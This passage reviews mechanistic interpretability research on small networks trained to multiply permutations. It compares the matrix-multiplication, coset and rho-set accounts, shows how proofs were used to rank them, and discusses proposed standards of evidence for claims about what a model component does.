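*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different but defensible ways of analysing a model were not interchangeable in practice, so the choice between them can matter.

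### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also disagreed about a real case, small networks trained to multiply permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of items, and performing two in a row gives a third, called their product. The 120 permutations of five items form what mathematicians call a group. Given two of them, a and b, a small network can learn to output the product ab.

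Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. The simplest useful one assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
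2. The hidden neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. The logit of each candidate answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This is largest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel to the identity.

Their main network was an MLP with one hidden layer. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly those of two representations, and the traces of these representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers removed the larger representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm doesn't use did not increase the loss.

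Chughtai and colleagues reported the same algorithm in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups. The two later studies that disputed and revised their account examined only MLPs with one hidden layer, so it is unclear how far the revisions apply to the transformers.

Few functional labels have evidence this good, since it combines weights, activations and ablations over every possible input. Yet Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that the neurons detect cosets.

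The six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 give a small example of a coset. Two of them, 123 and 213, leave 3 in last place. Combining these two in any order still leaves 3 last, so they form a subgroup. Combining each with the same further permutation gives a coset of the subgroup. Swapping the last two places gives 132 and 231, and swapping the first and last gives 321 and 312. Each coset therefore contains the orderings with 3 in a particular place.

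In the networks trained on five items, a coset neuron adds two numbers, one from each input permutation. Suppose it checks whether the product moves an item from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves that item to some place k and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as k goes from 1 to 5. The second moves the item in some place m to place 5 and contributes the negative of the number for m. If k equals m, the item ends up in place 5 and the numbers cancel. If k is 2 and m is 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active and rules this outcome out. Its activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs other neurons to rule out the outcome in those cases. Enough such neurons together rule out every permutation but the right one.

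Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. For more than 99% of the neurons, knowing a permutation's coset helped predict its contribution, and for most neurons the coset determined that contribution almost exactly, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For the larger of the two representations, the trace is the number of items that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore produce logits that look like traces without multiplying any matrices. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simple case of +1 and −1.

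### How a third account combined them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. In every network they examined, each neuron used a single representation and was also nearly constant on cosets. Neither account explained how the neurons work together to compute the product.

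Their own account depends on sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. For example, the permutations of three items can act as rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, which move its corners onto one another. Suppose a neuron's input is the position of one corner along a fixed line after the permutation is applied. This number comes from the matrices of a single representation, and it is also the same for both permutations that send the corner to a given place, which together form a coset.

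Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. They found a neuron for each pair of vectors b and b′ in the set. For inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, its weights are, up to scaling,

left input: bᵀρ(x)a  right input: −aᵀρ(y)b′  output: −bᵀρ(z)b′

Here a is the direction of the fixed line, which all the neurons in a circuit share. As a result, the logit of z depends only on how z differs from the right answer, and the circuit works the same way for every pair of inputs.

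This pattern across neurons, found by reading the weights more closely, settled the question. Interventions had been much less informative. Stander and colleagues had shown, for example, that reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts. But Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction.

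| Observation | Matrix multiplication | Cosets | ρ-sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron uses a single representation | Explained | Partly explained | Explained |
| Neurons are nearly constant on cosets | Not explained | Explained | Explained |
| Networks learn some representations more often than others of equal size | Not explained | Not addressed | Explained |
| How the neurons combine to give the product | Left open | Partly explained | Explained in about half the networks |

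The third row concerns two representations that both use 4 × 4 matrices. Networks learn one of them much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set for the one learned more often has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 vectors and needs 100.

Recent papers still use both of the older vocabularies, cosets and representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats approximate cosets as the structure common to different groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single representation. The proof covers two-layer networks that square their inputs, whereas the disputed networks use ReLU. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an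 open problem which representations a given network will learn.

### Comparing accounts by proof

Wu and colleagues also compared the accounts by how much each one lets us prove about a network. Their program uses the network's weights and an explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network and a limit on how much smaller the real margin could be. If the ideal margin is 5, the program can guarantee the right answer when the real margin is at most 3 smaller, but not when it could be 6 smaller, even if the network gets the answer right. The share of guaranteed inputs is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

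Running the network on all 14,400 input pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to make the proof faster than this full check. On average, the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and the full check took 2.20 seconds.

Across 100 networks trained on five items, the coset account gave a guaranteed lower bound of 0% for every network. The ρ-set account's bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers inspected the weights and found that 45 networks departed from the ρ-set account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

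A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for the rival coset account themselves, and they concede that some of its assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. The comparison therefore shows that the ρ-set account is more complete, but it doesn't show that the neurons fail to detect cosets. The method would be difficult to extend to language models because it needs a known right answer for every possible input.

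### Does a label have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it predicts what the model does and what will happen when someone intervenes. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a known behaviour on familiar inputs. It works less well for a functional label, which is meant to describe a component's role in the model, because rival labels can make the same predictions on every tested input and different ones elsewhere. The published algorithm for the naming task predicted the model's behaviour well on the original sentences but not on those in which both names occur twice.

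More varied data can remove some of the ambiguity, as it did for head 10.7. So can a full analysis of the weights, which settled much of the dispute over group multiplication. But two teams had already studied those networks with every input and every weight available, and they still disagreed. Even with all the evidence, researchers can't choose between accounts until someone thinks of a comparison that distinguishes them, and a language model allows far more possible comparisons than those networks do.

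Researchers can also rank accounts without claiming that the best one is unique. They do this with proofs for small networks, and could do it for single heads with explained-effect scores, such as the 76.9% for copy suppression in head 10.7. But a ranking includes only the accounts that someone has proposed, so a better one may be missing. The ranking also depends on what counts as good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation left more than one.

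### Proposed standards of evidence

Several papers from 2026 propose rules for claims of this kind. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow and which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. An ablation, for example, supports the claim that removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not the claim that the behaviour arises only there. The last requirement bears most directly on whether a component has only one role, because researchers would have to list the rival labels they haven't excluded.

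Lin and Liu (2026), who give no affiliation, argue in *Position* that every causal claim should come with its assumptions, a test of at least one of them and a statement of what would change if they failed. They found no section on such assumptions in any of the 10 papers they chose, and 5 of these used a measure such as faithfulness in place of the missing argument. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. The coders also disagreed on 43% of the papers about how fully the assumptions were disclosed. The proposal is sensible even if the audits are unreliable.

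*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute over group multiplication as its opening example. It proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and from which shared guidelines could develop. Six of the seven authors list the company Martian as an affiliation. The paper attributes the conflict partly to inconsistent methods, but the two teams used the same task and architecture and differed mainly in which properties of the weights they studied. A checklist might not have caught that difference, though a place to post follow-up analyses could have led to the third account sooner.

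*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that three common kinds of evidence are not enough to assign a role to an attention head: that the head matters to the output, that it carries readable information, and that its ablation can be undone. The paper argues that interventions matched to the proposed role are also needed. Its evidence comes from simple computation prompts and a small model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, proposes judging methods on five dimensions, including completeness and stability.

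The usefulness of a standard also depends on how carefully people apply it. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page, scores copy suppression against a long list of criteria and calls the evidence "causally suggestive". It gives only partial credit for excluding alternatives, because suppression could be a side effect of some broader computation. That criticism is fair, but the page also says that nobody has tested the mechanism outside GPT-2 Small, although McDougall and colleagues looked for it in several other models.
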